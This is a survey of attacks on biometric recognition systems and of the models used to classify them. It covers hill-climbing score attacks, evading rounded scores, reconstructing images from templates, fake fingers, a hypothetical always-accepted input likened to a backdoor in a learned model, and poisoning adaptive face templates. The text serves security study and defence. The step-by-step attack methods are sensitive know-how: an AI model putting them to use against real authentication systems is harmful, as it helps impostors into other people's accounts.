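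An attacker with a collection of strangers' fingerprints will get past a matcher with a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 after about 1,000 attempts on average, even if billions of billions of minutia patterns are possible in theory. *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint* (2013) likewise concludes that when a fingerprint is used to lock a cryptographic key, attacks through the false accept rate are a serious risk even where brute force is impractical, and that one finger is not enough to make the system secure. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) adds that a large database makes the attack even easier if the attacker does not care whom he impersonates.

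The false accept rate is therefore the right standard for judging a cleverer attack. If a system has a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, an attack that needs thousands of attempts is slower than trying other people's fingerprints.

### Hill climbing

A brute-force attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If the matcher also reports its similarity score, he can tell whether one failure came closer than another. Hill climbing uses that information. Adler, in *Biometric System Security*, credits Colin Soutar and colleagues with first proposing the attack on biometrics and describes its general form, which is short:

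1. Try several starting inputs and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Change it slightly, in a way that keeps it plausible as a biometric sample.
3. Submit the changed version. If the score has gone up, keep the change; if not, discard it.
4. Repeat until the score passes the threshold or stops rising.

The attacks depend largely on keeping the altered images plausible. Adler reports that changing random pixels in an image does not work. Face attacks instead add small amounts of an eigenface, one of a set of standard patterns of light and dark computed from a collection of faces. Combined in the right proportions, these patterns approximate a face.

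Umut Uludag and Anil Jain published a version for fingerprints in 2004, which attacks at point 4 with lists of minutiae rather than an image. The attacker knows the template format and the image size but not the template, the number of minutiae in it or the threshold. He starts with 100 random lists of 25 minutiae each, takes the best, and tries in turn moving a minutia to a neighbouring position or angle, adding one, replacing one and deleting one. Uludag and Jain tested the attack on 160 accounts, with the threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent. It took an average of 271 attempts per account (also reported in Sunily's 2008 slides on the paper), compared with the 1,000 that the false accept rate implies.

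Uludag's 2006 dissertation improved the attack by using general knowledge of fingerprints. Experts sort prints into a few classes by the overall pattern of the ridges. In each class, minutiae are more common in some regions than others and tend to point in certain directions. The attacker guesses the class, starting with the most common, and places minutiae accordingly. The average fell to 182 attempts, including the first 100, which the attack used to choose a starting point. Individual accounts took between 107 and 531 attempts.

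In one account, the template had 16 minutiae and the threshold was 12.22. The best of the 100 random lists scored 5.6. The score rose to 8.6 by attempt 150 and 10.5 by attempt 175, and at attempt 192 it reached 13.3 and the system accepted the list. The accepted list had 10 minutiae, 5 of which agreed with the real ones. Across all accounts, the successful lists had an average of 6.8 agreeing minutiae, compared with 13.5 for genuine users. Uludag suggests that a matcher could require more minutiae to agree, though it would then reject more genuine users.

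### A replication with different results

Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, repeated the attack on two other matchers. One was NFIS2, free reference software from NIST. The other was a prototype smartcard that stored the template and did the matching itself. The researchers did not know the card's matching algorithm, but the card returned a score from 0 to 100, which was enough for the attack to work.

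They attacked 150 fingerprint templates on each system and counted an attack as a success only if it needed fewer attempts than brute force would on average. The limit was 1,000 attempts for NFIS2, at a false accept rate of 0.10 per cent, and 640 for the card, at about 0.16 per cent. They let the attacks continue to 5,000 attempts on NFIS2 and 2,000 on the card to see how many accounts they could eventually break into.

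| System | Version of the attack | Broken within the brute-force limit | Broken by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFIS2 | Four kinds of change, 38 starting minutiae | 2 of 150 | 64 of 150 |
| NFIS2 | The same, keeping to the region where minutiae usually lie | 7 of 150 | 85 of 150 |
| NFIS2 | The same region, only adding and replacing minutiae | 40 of 150 | 143 of 150 |
| Smartcard | Four kinds of change, 25 starting minutiae, same region | 52 of 150 | 132 of 150 |
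| Smartcard | The same, only adding and replacing minutiae | 123 of 150 | 146 of 150 |

Uludag and Jain's method had broken every account in their own test, but it broke two of 150 on NFIS2 within the limit. Dropping the steps that nudged or deleted minutiae, which seldom raised the score, increased the number of accounts broken from 7 to 40. Starting with 38 minutiae, the average in the researchers' database, worked best on NFIS2, while starting with 25 worked best on the card. An attacker without a copy of the system to practise on would not know which version of the attack to use.

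The limit of 1,000 attempts is the average number that brute force needs, so some brute-force attacks will take longer. If every attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, brute force breaks about 63 per cent of accounts within 1,000 attempts. By that standard, hill climbing did better than brute force on the smartcard, with 82 per cent, and clearly worse on NFIS2, with 27 per cent at best.

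Martinez-Diaz and colleagues accept that hill climbing was less effective than brute force on NFIS2, but note that it needs fewer resources. The false accept rate is measured on real fingerprints, so a brute-force attacker needs more than a thousand real templates to achieve that rate, while a hill-climbing attacker needs no real templates because he generates artificial ones. Trying random artificial templates without the feedback used in hill climbing would take more attempts than the false accept rate implies.

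One of Uludag's results supports this, although he did not use it to make this point. As a defence, he had the matcher return a random number below the threshold after every failed attempt. None of the 160 accounts was broken into within 1,200 attempts. If each artificial template had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acceptance, about 70 per cent of the accounts should have been broken into by chance. So the score helped an attacker without any fingerprints much more than the comparison between 271 and 1,000 suggests.

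In 2002 Bolle and colleagues described hill climbing as similar to brute force, which they thought would take a prohibitive number of attempts. Their example was an attacker who submits a print with hundreds of minutiae, hoping that enough of them match. This is a wolf attack, because the attacker does not improve the print between attempts. Later experiments showed that the three attacks depend on different things. Brute force depends on how often strangers' prints match, a wolf attack on flaws in the matching rule, and hill climbing on how much an attacker can learn from the score. The experiments also showed that hill climbing could not be dismissed as prohibitive, although an attacker could get most of the reduction from 2⁸⁰ attempts to 182 by using real fingerprints, without hill climbing.

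Researchers had to tailor early hill-climbing attacks to the matcher. Galbally (2009) tested a more general version, first developed on signatures, against a face recognition system. It works on any matcher that represents each sample by a fixed number of values. The attack broke into more than 85 per cent of the accounts it was tried on, and was faster than brute force at every threshold tested.

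### Hiding the score

Hill climbing works only if the system reveals its match scores. Uludag writes that most commercial systems of the time did, although a cash dispenser, for example, has no reason to tell a customer more than yes or no. Some systems had a reason to reveal scores, because a system that combines a finger with a face needs both scores to reach a decision. Uludag's random scores would spoil that combination. He also considered locking an account after, say, 20 failures in a day, but an attacker who needs 200 attempts could spread them over ten days.

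Soutar and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the matcher reports its score only in coarse steps, so that a small improvement would usually leave the reported score unchanged. BioAPI, a specification for connecting biometric software, included the recommendation.

In 2004 Adler found a way around the rounding of match scores. Suppose a matcher rounds its scores down to the nearest ten, and the attacker's current face image has a true score of 44. If he raises it to 45, the reported score stays at 40. He therefore chooses one quarter of the image to improve and gradually adds noise to the diagonally opposite quarter until the reported score drops to 30. The true score is now just under 40. If adding an eigenface to the first quarter raises the true score even slightly, the reported score returns to 40. He keeps the improvement, removes the noise and repeats the process with another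 quarter. The method still worked when each step in the score corresponded to a 10 per cent change in the confidence of a match.

An attacker can also derive a score from a system that doesn't compute one. In *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, Adler (2005) attacked a design in which a secret code can be recovered only with a sample from the enrolled person. To allow for natural variation, the design stores each bit of the secret in five places and takes a majority vote. The five mostly agree when the face is the right one but split when it is random, so Adler used the degree of agreement as a score. A random image scores about 0.38 and a perfect one scores 1. His attack reached 1, while other pictures of the enrolled person scored only 0.82 to 0.86.

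This demonstration used a simplified version of a published algorithm, with a secret of only 20 bits. Adler used faces because he already had the software for them, and he calls the setup unrealistic. The company behind the original design said it had since made improvements. Still, the experiment shows that removing the score from the screen may not be enough if an attacker has the template and the software and can watch the intermediate steps. Adler advises either returning only a match or non-match decision or restricting what anyone can submit. The second remedy means protecting points 2 and 4.

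### Rebuilding a face or finger from a template

An impostor can use any image from which the system extracts features similar to the victim's, without needing the victim's original image. Vendors had long assured customers that a stolen template was harmless because nobody could turn it back into a picture. According to Adler, they argued that a template records features and not pixels, draws on only a small part of the image, takes up a few hundred bytes, and has a format that is a trade secret. These reasons only concern whether the original image can be recovered.

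Christopher Hill showed this for fingerprints in 2001, in an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University. He worked out the format of a commercial vendor's templates and wrote software that drew a pattern of lines to fit the minutiae. The software tried different ridge directions and positions for the centre of the print, and kept the version with the highest match score. The drawings did not look like fingerprints, but the vendor's matcher accepted them. Uludag remarks that the thesis contains few experimental results, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

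Arun Ross and colleagues later reported a success rate. They estimated the ridge flow from groups of three minutiae and drew ridges along it, without using match scores. A commercial system accepted about 23 per cent of the resulting images in a test based on 2,000 fingerprints. That rate would be low for a genuine user, but it is hundreds of times higher than a stranger's.

For faces and irises, Adler considers the problem trivial in most cases. Many of these templates come from a transformation that is approximately linear. If *x* is the image, *H* the transformation and *y* the template, then

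y = Hx

and anyone who knows *H* can calculate an approximate image as x̂ = H†y, where H† is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a transformation that discards information.

Adler demonstrated another attack, hill climbing, in 2003. He started with an arbitrary face image, added small amounts of eigenfaces and kept the changes that raised the match score. According to Uludag, after about 4,000 attempts the final images' scores on three commercial face recognition systems corresponded to almost 99.9 per cent confidence in a match. The eigenfaces can come from a public collection of strangers' faces. Adler did not read the stored template, so encrypting it would not have prevented the attack.

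Encryption protects a template from direct image reconstruction, at least until the system decrypts it for matching, but only control over inputs and scores protects it from a hill-climbing attack. Both attacks also combine points that the IBM list treats separately. A thief who copies a template at point 6 can make an image from it and inject that image at point 2, or use it to make a fake for the sensor at point 1, so a designer who secures each point against its listed attack may still miss the sequence.

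### Hill climbing and query attacks on learned models

Machine learning researchers later developed query attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs to a trained model and uses its outputs to choose the next input. Hill climbing has the same basic structure. The attacker queries the program repeatedly to maximize its output score and needs no access to its internals. Adler describes hill climbing as just one kind of optimization and reports that standard alternatives perform as well or better. Operators can defend against both attacks in similar ways, by hiding the scores, making them coarser or limiting the number of queries.

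Uludag's attack targets a matcher that compares minutiae by rules that programmers wrote, and it exploits no error that the matcher learned from examples. The attacker is looking for a good enough imitation of one customer's template. When he finds it, he has broken one account and must start again for the next. By contrast, an attacker who finds a weakness in a trained classifier may be able to use it on many inputs. Une's wolf is closer to that case, because a single input can match many people.

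Hill climbing also lacks the defining constraint of the best-known evasion attacks, which is that the attacker starts with a genuine input and may make only changes too small for a person to notice. A list of minutiae sent in at point 4 doesn't have to look like anything, and Hill's line drawings would not have fooled a guard. Finally, the biometric attacks of these years needed a score, even if coarse or indirect. Some later query attacks use only the model's final decision, usually by starting from an input that the model already classifies as the attacker wishes and moving it towards the genuine one. To start such an attack on a fingerprint matcher that answers only yes or no, an attacker would need an input the matcher accepts, which would already give him access.

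## Longer lists and the objections to them, 2003 to 2008

While some researchers measured how well individual attacks worked, others identified more points where a system could be attacked, and by 2005 one model had 20. Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, traces this growth from the IBM list of eight and argues that the newer models had become too complicated for the people who had to use them.

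### What the additions caught

Roberts credits James Wayman of San Jose State University with dividing a biometric system into five subsystems, which Wayman, Jain and colleagues (2005) list in *Biometric Systems* as data collection, transmission, signal processing, storage and decision. The Wayman chapter that Roberts cites was about testing how well biometric devices perform and came out in 1999, two years before the earliest confirmed version of the IBM list, though Roberts treats the division as a refinement of earlier attack models. Wayman was describing a system, and other people later looked for weak points in his description.

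A separate decision subsystem draws attention to the threshold. In the eight-point diagram, the matcher's result goes straight to the application, so a designer may overlook who can change the threshold. An attacker who lowers it lets in more impostors without touching the templates, the channels or the matcher's program.

In 2005 Bartlow and Cukic of West Virginia University combined parts of the earlier models and added three components: administrative supervision, the IT environment and token presentation. Roberts counts 20 potential attack points and 22 possible vulnerabilities in their framework. He does not define the three additions, but other publications of the period suggest what each covers.

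Administrative supervision covers the people who run the system. INCITS, a US standards committee, says in its *Study Report on Biometrics in E-Authentication* (2007) that administration includes setting thresholds, controlling how the system captures samples and deciding doubtful scores. The eight points describe interference with the machinery, but a corrupt administrator can use it exactly as its designers intended. Roberts cites a 2005 survey of computer crime in New Zealand, in which 60 per cent of the organisations that had suffered incidents reported some from outside and 70 per cent reported some from inside. The survey was not about biometrics, so it supports only the general point that insiders are a threat.

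The IT environment consists of the operating systems, networks and other software that the biometric system depends on. An attacker who takes over a server may get the feature extractor, the matcher and the template database together. Under the eight-point list, this would count as three attacks, with no indication of their common cause. Roberts also warns about connected systems owned by others, since the biometric operator often has little control over them.

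Token presentation concerns the card or other object a person uses to claim an identity. The claim determines which template the matcher will use, but it does not appear in the eight-point diagram. Adler points out that even a highly secure passport may be issued on the basis of a birth certificate from a local government office, a hospital or a religious authority. A forger who can get such a certificate does not need to forge the passport.

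By 2002, the IBM researchers had already extended their list from eight attack points to 11 and discussed dishonest operators. Bartlow and Cukic's framework, which has 20 points, therefore added less than a comparison with the original eight suggests.

Dividing the existing components more finely also revealed new attacks. Adler describes ten modules, including segmentation, which finds the face or finger in an image before the extractor measures it. If a surveillance system assumes that a face has two eyes, it may not detect the face of someone who covers one eye. Another module checks sample quality. If an attacker gets it to accept a poor image at enrolment, the system may lower its threshold to cope with that image, in some cases for every user.

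Adler mentions a related attack on matchers that calculate a single threshold from the differences between enrolled people. An attacker could shift the threshold for everyone by enrolling specially designed samples, which would be a form of poisoning. Adler calls attacks on the matcher "somewhat obscure" and reports no experiment with this attack.

The committee's report describes another form of poisoning. Some systems use template self-update, revising a stored template with newly accepted samples. INCITS warns that an impostor who resembles the customer, such as a close relative of the same sex, could use these updates to move the customer's template towards the impostor's own features. It recommends updating the template only when the match score is high or other evidence supports the claimed identity.

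INCITS settled on 13 attack points. The first five numbers match the IBM list of 2001, but after that the two diverge.

| Place of attack | IBM 2001 | INCITS 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Connection from sensor to feature extractor | 2 | 2 |
| Feature extractor | 3 | 3 |
| Connection from extractor to matcher | 4 | 4 |
| Matcher | 5 | 5 |
| Connection from database to matcher | 7 | 6 |
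| Template database | 6 | 7 |
| Connection from matcher to decision module | none | 8 |
| Decision module | none | 9 |
| Decision on its way to the application | 8 | 10 |
| Protected application | none | 11 |
| Checking of identity documents before enrolment | none | 12 |
| Enrolment | none | 13 |

Template self-update has no number here, even though the report discusses it as an attack. The relative shifts the template towards her own face by standing in front of the sensor, at point 1, and the damage appears in the database, at INCITS's point 7. Someone who checked each component on the list for tampering would find none.

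### An objection from practice

Roberts complains that "these models have become increasingly complex" and therefore less useful to practitioners. Attacks differ in who carries them out, which route they take and which weakness they exploit, and he thinks a single diagram cannot show all this clearly. He proposes to analyse these three dimensions separately, assess the risk in each, and then merge the results.

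The first dimension is the threat agent. Roberts takes three categories from a 2001 British government draft: the impostor, the attacker, and the authorised user who compromises the system by accident. The second is the threat vector, or route of attack, for which he lists 17 headings. The third is the system vulnerability, for which he lists five areas, from operating systems to hardware, and adds three management issues, such as who can change the threshold remotely.

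Seventeen headings are hardly simpler than 20 attack points, especially as one heading, connections with other systems, contains at least two attack routes. They come with another block diagram, which Roberts adapted from the British draft and an early version of the INCITS report. Several headings are useful, though. One covers reactivating the print that the last user left on the sensor, for instance by laying a bag of warm water over it. Another covers denial of service, such as disabling an optical sensor with a strobe light. Roberts notes that the attacker may want staff to notice the failure, because they will then switch to a backup procedure that they seldom practise and that is easier to cheat.

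Assessing the three agents, 17 vectors and eight areas of vulnerability separately leaves 28 entries to assess instead of 408 possible combinations. But the risk often depends on the combination. A remotely adjustable threshold is a modest risk if only strangers without a password might attack, but a serious one if a bribed administrator might. Roberts gives no rule for merging the separate assessments, so assessors must still work out how the dimensions combine.

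His categories of agent also fit badly with his emphasis on insiders. An employee who deliberately lowers the threshold is an authorised user, but that category covers only accidents, so the employee counts as an "attacker" along with outsiders. The table of defences is also too broad to show what stops a replayed signal. It sets 16 measures against six broad kinds of protection, and four of the measures, including physical security, apply to all six.

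The INCITS report deals with complexity by showing which threats a particular system can ignore. It keeps the long list and puts countermeasures beside each threat. The US government sorts online transactions into four levels by how much harm a mistaken identity could do. For a level 1 transaction, such as applying for a park permit, the report requires protection only against eavesdropping and lucky false matches. Level 2 adds replay and theft from the database, level 3 adds fake traits and hill climbing, and level 4 adds malicious software and substituted devices. The report also redraws the diagram for different arrangements of sensor, server and card. A designer can start with 13 points and cross some out, which seems a better answer to the objection than dividing the list in three.

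Roberts still had a point about the audience, because organisations already had standard procedures for managing risk. These start with who might attack and how likely an attack is, and a numbered diagram shows neither.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with what the attacker wants and works backwards. Bruce Schneier introduced the method in 1999, the same year as his column on biometrics. In his example, which Adler retells, the goal at the top is to open a safe. The branches below it are picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and exploiting a bad installation. Learning the combination is further divided into eavesdropping, bribery and other methods. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others are steps the attacker must complete together (AND).

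Cukic and Bartlow drew attack trees for biometric systems in addition to their long list. Adler reproduces part of one, for the attack in which a thief turns a stolen template back into an image. The tree groups the steps that a list of attack points would separate, and the AND node joining them shows that blocking any one step blocks that route.

Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess, in *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, apply the method at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany. The goal at the top of their tree is to get the system to accept the wrong person. An attacker can use a fake finger, revive a print left on the sensor, find someone whose real finger happens to match, or use the victim's own finger, which includes cutting it off. They observe that with a biometric lock, the user's limbs also need protection.

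The tree leaves out most of the IBM list. Henniger and colleagues wanted to compare fingerprints with passwords, so they considered only threats specific to biometrics and assumed that nobody could read or alter the stored templates. They say an evaluator of a real system would have to check that assumption. A tree includes only the attack routes its author thought of, and going through the attack points one by one is a good way to find the missing branches.

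### Scoring a fake finger

Trees become more useful when each step has a cost. The Common Criteria, an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of computer products, provides one way to estimate it. The evaluator calculates an attack potential, roughly the least effort needed to devise an attack and carry it out. This is the sum of points for five factors:

- Time runs from 0 points for a day or less, through 1 for up to a week and 4 for up to a month, to 19 for more than six months.
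- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for its most closely guarded secrets.
- Opportunity, meaning the access the attacker needs, runs from 0 for unlimited to 10 for difficult.
- Equipment runs from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds made to order.

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. An attack that is impossible in practice scores infinity.

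Suppose a thief wants to impersonate the bank customer from the first section at a fingerprint reader. He must lift her print from something she has touched, make a fake finger from it, and get past the reader's liveness detection, which tests whether a finger belongs to a living person. Henniger and colleagues score the three steps as follows.

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Rating |
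|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the print | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 14 | Moderate |
| Make the fake finger | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Basic |
| Get past liveness detection | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 | High |

Making the finger is the easiest step. The researchers made moulds from stored fingerprint images, hardened them with ultraviolet light, and cast fingers in wax, gelatine and dental material. With liveness detection switched off, they could make a matching fake for every type of sensor they tested, though no single material worked on all of them. Lifting a good print from an uncooperative victim is harder, mainly because the thief gets few chances. The researchers did less to support the scores for lifting the print and defeating liveness detection, and called for further study of both.

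Henniger and colleagues take the highest score among steps joined by AND, so the whole attack scores 22, or High. Without liveness detection, it scores 14, or Moderate. They take the lowest score among alternatives joined by OR, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.

Taking the highest score can underrate an attack with several steps, because the thief needs both the rare chance to lift the print and the inside knowledge to defeat the liveness test. Adding the highest value in each column gives 4 + 6 + 7 + 10 + 4 = 31, which is Beyond High. Without the liveness test, this method gives 18, which is still Moderate. The rating for the reader with the liveness test therefore depends a good deal on how the scores are combined, and also on who the attacker is. Someone who helped to design the sensor already has the secret information that accounts for 7 of the 22 points, which leaves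 15, or Moderate. Henniger and colleagues think liveness detection may do little against insiders.

The OR rule produces a more practical result. Henniger and colleagues give 14 to 20 points to the attacker who uses his own finger and hopes to resemble somebody. If the system limits the attempts on each account, he must move from one account to the next. The number he must try for a 95 per cent chance of success is

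N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − FAR)

where FAR is the false accept rate. At a rate of 5 in 10,000, N is about 5,990. That is a lot of trouble if every account requires a stolen smartcard, and much less if it requires only a user name. Liveness detection has no effect on him, since his finger is alive. A better liveness test may therefore raise the score of the fake finger from 14 to 22 and leave the system as a whole at 20 or below, because the attacker can switch to the other route.

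Few biometric products had gone through such an evaluation. Henniger and colleagues report that the certified products had reached only the second level of assurance, which they describe as low. They also report that evaluators still disagreed about how to relate a false accept rate to password strength.

Effort scores also leave out the attacker's reasons for attacking. In *Attack Trees for System Protection against Evolving Biometric Presentation Attacks* (2017), Marasco, Shehab, Rauf and Cukic conclude that attack trees do not adequately represent motivation, the attacker's fear of getting caught, or public knowledge of a flaw. An attack can become common soon after a vendor announces a flaw and issues a repair, because many owners take time to install it. To fill this gap, the four authors use a set of 42 cards that prompt designers to think about an attacker's motives, resources and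 methods, and about the harm to people.

An attack tree also depends on the goal at its root, and one with false acceptance at the root would omit the threat of false rejection. *A False Rejection Oriented Threat Model* (2005) considers a police gun that recognises its owner's grip. The worst failure is that the gun does not fire for its owner, and the false reject rate has to be below 1 in 10,000, the accepted failure rate for police weapons. The paper proposes trees organised by who, how and what, on the grounds that ordinary attack trees do not prompt such specific questions.

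### Causes instead of places

In 2008, Jain and colleagues reduced the number of categories, whereas Bartlow and Cukic had increased it. They summarise the weaknesses of biometric systems in a fishbone diagram, in which possible causes of a failure branch off a central line like ribs off a spine. The diagram has four main ribs, and its first division is between intrinsic failure and attack by an adversary.

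An intrinsic failure is a mistake the system makes without anyone trying to deceive it. Two people may have similar faces, or the sensor may fail to capture a dry finger. Jain and colleagues also call this a zero-effort attack, and the error rates they collect show why it matters for security. In a 2004 test of voice recognition, for example, systems wrongly accepted 2 to 5 per cent of impostors.

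The other three ribs are kinds of adversary attack. The first is poor administration, which includes fraud at enrolment and abuse of the procedures for people the system cannot handle. The second is insecure infrastructure, which includes replay, hill climbing, Trojan horses and stolen templates. The third, which Jain and colleagues call biometric overtness, is how easily an attacker can obtain a trait that its owner displays or leaves on surfaces. All four causes can let an intruder in, and most can also keep a legitimate user out.

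The two classes overlap more than the diagram shows. The man who tries his own finger on 5,990 accounts is an adversary, but he relies entirely on the system's intrinsic errors. The classes differ by intention, which the matcher cannot detect. The distinction still helps in choosing remedies, because a more accurate matcher would stop this man but not a thief who intercepts the decision on its way to the application.

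Most of the IBM list falls under insecure infrastructure. Jain and colleagues reprint the eight points and sort them into four groups, each with its own kind of defence.

| Group | Points in the 2001 list | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 1 | Liveness detection |
| Interfaces between modules | 2, 4, 7, 8 | Encryption, with time stamps or challenge and response against replay |
| Software modules | 3, 5 | Secure execution of programs |
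| Template database | 6 | Template protection, or keeping all the components on one card |

Four groups are easier to remember than 20 attack points, and an engineer choosing defences may need little more. But the grouping hides differences between attackers. Points 7 and 8 fall into the same group, although only an attack at point 7 requires a template. The four groups also omit administrators, enrolment and identity documents, which the longer lists had added and which appear on a different rib of the fishbone.

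### An input the matcher always accepts

In discussing attacks on software modules, Jain and colleagues raise a problem that none of the lists had described clearly. They say software needs algorithmic integrity, meaning that it should handle every possible input in a desirable way. Their counterexample is a flawed matcher that reports a match whenever it receives one particular input, X₀, no matter whose template it compares X₀ with.

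An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss this. The testers use samples from real people. If such a sample produces X₀ with probability *q*, the chance that X₀ turns up at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq, when nq is small.

If *q* is one in a trillion and the testers run a million attempts, they have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing X₀. Even if it appeared, it would add one false accept to the roughly one thousand that a matcher with a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent would produce anyway. But an attacker who knows X₀ and can deliver it to the matcher is accepted every time.

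Jain and colleagues present X₀ as a hypothetical case, but Une and colleagues had found a real one the year before, a universal wolf for finger-vein matching. Calculating the wolf attack probability would reveal such a flaw, but the calculation can be hard. Une and colleagues could work out the best input because the matcher they studied used a simple published rule. A vendor's matcher may be far more complicated, and its rules may be secret.

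X₀ fits awkwardly into the IBM list. Point 5 describes an attacker who overrides the matcher, but here nobody has altered the program, and the software would pass a check that it is the vendor's original version. The attacker either sends X₀ at point 4 or finds an object that makes the sensor and extractor produce it. Protecting the connection at point 4 removes the first option. The matcher could also reject inputs that no human trait could produce, as Ratha and colleagues had suggested for fingerprints with too many minutiae, but this works only for the kinds of abnormal input the programmer anticipated.

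A dishonest programmer could also put X₀ in deliberately, much as an attacker can plant a backdoor in a learned model, and the accuracy test would still not reveal it.

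## Adversarial machine learning takes up biometrics, 2006 to 2015

In every numbered list so far, the matcher is a finished program. An attacker may replace it or find a fault in it, but ordinary use does not change it. Many machine learning systems, however, keep learning from the data they receive, and an attacker may supply some of that data. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Early work in the field dealt mostly with spam filters and network security, and by 2012 a group at the University of Cagliari was applying it to face recognition.

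### Three axes of attack

The Cagliari group took its classification of attacks from five computer scientists at Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, use an intrusion detection system as their example. It learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. They classify attacks on its learning along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the system learns by tampering with its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for errors that the trained system already makes.
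- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one data point or a few, such as a particular intrusion that has to get through. An indiscriminate attacker will settle for any intrusion that works. These are the two ends of a continuous scale.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless, and its operators may switch it off.

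The three axes used by Barreno and colleagues have two values each, which makes eight combinations. The IBM list also has eight entries, but this is a coincidence. The IBM researchers sorted attacks by the component or connection attacked, while Barreno and colleagues sorted them by what the attacker does to the learning. They did not divide the system into parts, and they deliberately left out the step that turns raw network events into data points, which corresponds to a feature extractor.

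They did not apply their axes to biometrics, but it is easy to do so:

| Attack | IBM point (2001) | Influence | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the camera a fake face to get in today | 1 | Exploratory | Integrity |
| Show a series of fakes to move a customer's template towards the attacker's face | 1 | Causative | Integrity |
| Show a series of fakes to move the template away from the customer's face | 1 | Causative | Availability |
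| Overwrite the customer's template in the database | 6 | Causative, roughly | Either |
| Change "reject" to "accept" on the way to the application | 8 | None | Outside the scheme |

The IBM list gives the first three attacks the same number, although they need different defences. The last attack does not fit on the axes because it bypasses the learner. Barreno and colleagues reserve the word "attack" for attacks on a learner and call breaking into a computer an intrusion. Their axes would help someone decide whether to let a system retrain itself, but not which cable to encrypt.

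None of the paper's 42 references is about biometrics. They cover spam filtering, intrusion detection, learning theory and game theory. The closest to a biometric attack is a 1998 analysis of digital watermarks, hidden marks that a public program can detect. An attacker can query the program repeatedly to work out how to remove the mark, and randomizing the program's threshold forces him to make more queries. Adler's hill climbing against face recognition uses much the same idea, but Barreno and colleagues do not cite it. They may still have known the IBM list, but the paper contains no evidence that the list influenced the axes.

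### A sphere that follows its data

Barreno and colleagues worked out exactly one causative attack's effect on a simple detector that treats each network event as a point in space. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training points and retrains on the points it accepts.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a point G well outside this sphere. He sends a point just inside the edge, on the line from the centre to G. The detector accepts the point and includes it in the average, so the centre moves slightly towards G. He can then place his next point slightly further along the line.

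The attack slows down as it proceeds, because each accepted point joins the average and makes it harder to move. If the detector starts with N honest points and the attacker must move the centre by D radii, he needs at least

N × (eᴰ − 1)

points, even if he supplies all the new data. A smaller sphere is safer, because the same distance is then more radii.

This exponential growth is reassuring, but it depends on the detector never discarding old points. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, considered that unrealistic for a system that must adapt to changing traffic. They analysed a detector that gives each new point the same weight, however many it has already seen. The attacker then needs only N × D points, so they concluded that such a detector is not secure.

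The same geometry applies to biometrics. The centre of the sphere is a customer's template, and the sphere contains the samples similar enough to trigger template self-update. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied the analysis to faces in 2012, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. Its 11 references include work by Barreno and colleagues and by Kloft and Laskov, but none by the IBM researchers.

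### Poisoning a face template

The system that Biggio and colleagues attacked represents each face as a mixture of eigenfaces, the standard patterns of light and dark that Adler also used. A face is then a list of numbers, or a point in space. The customer's template is the average of her *n* enrolment images. When someone claims her identity, the matcher measures the distance *d* between the new sample and her template and computes the score

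s = 1 / (1 + d)

A perfect match scores 1, and a sample at distance 1 scores 0.5. The system accepts the person if the score *s* is at least the acceptance threshold *t*. If *s* also reaches a stricter update threshold θ, the system revises the template. The stricter threshold is meant to limit updates to high-confidence matches.

The update moves the template *c* a fraction of the way towards the new sample *x*:

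c′ = c + (x − c) / n

Biggio and colleagues compared two policies for updating the template. Under the infinite window policy, the system keeps every sample in the average, so *n* rises by one before each update and later samples count for less. Under the finite window policy, *n* stays fixed and the template keeps adapting at the same rate.

The attacker claims the victim's identity and shows the camera a series of fake faces, which he can print on paper. Each fake lies on the straight line from the victim's template to the attacker's, as far along as the update threshold allows. To a person, the series would look like one face gradually morphing into the other. Once the updates have moved the template far enough, the attacker can use his own face.

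The INCITS report had warned that an impostor who resembles a customer could exploit template updates, five years before Biggio and colleagues described this weakness in adaptive biometric systems. They believed they were the first to point it out. In their attack, the impostor doesn't have to resemble the customer, because he can manufacture the intermediate faces, and they calculated how many he needs.

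### How many fake faces

A sample triggers an update if 1/(1 + d) ≥ θ. Rearranging this gives the greatest distance at which a fake still works:

r = 1/θ − 1

In one example, *n* is 10, the distance *D* between the two people's templates is 3, and the update threshold is 0.5, which makes *r* equal to 1.

Under the finite window policy, every fake moves the template by r/n, which is 0.1. If the victim's template starts at 0 and the attacker's is at 3, the first fake goes at 1 and moves the template to 0.1. The second goes at 1.1 and moves it to 0.2. The number of fakes needed to cover the whole distance is

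i = n × D / r = 10 × 3 / 1 = 30

Under the infinite window policy, the first fake moves the template by 1/11, the second by 1/12, and the hundredth by only 1/110. After *i* fakes it has moved

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)]

which is never more than r × ln(1 + i/n). Setting this upper limit equal to *D* gives

i ≥ n × (e^(D/r) − 1) = 10 × (e³ − 1) ≈ 191

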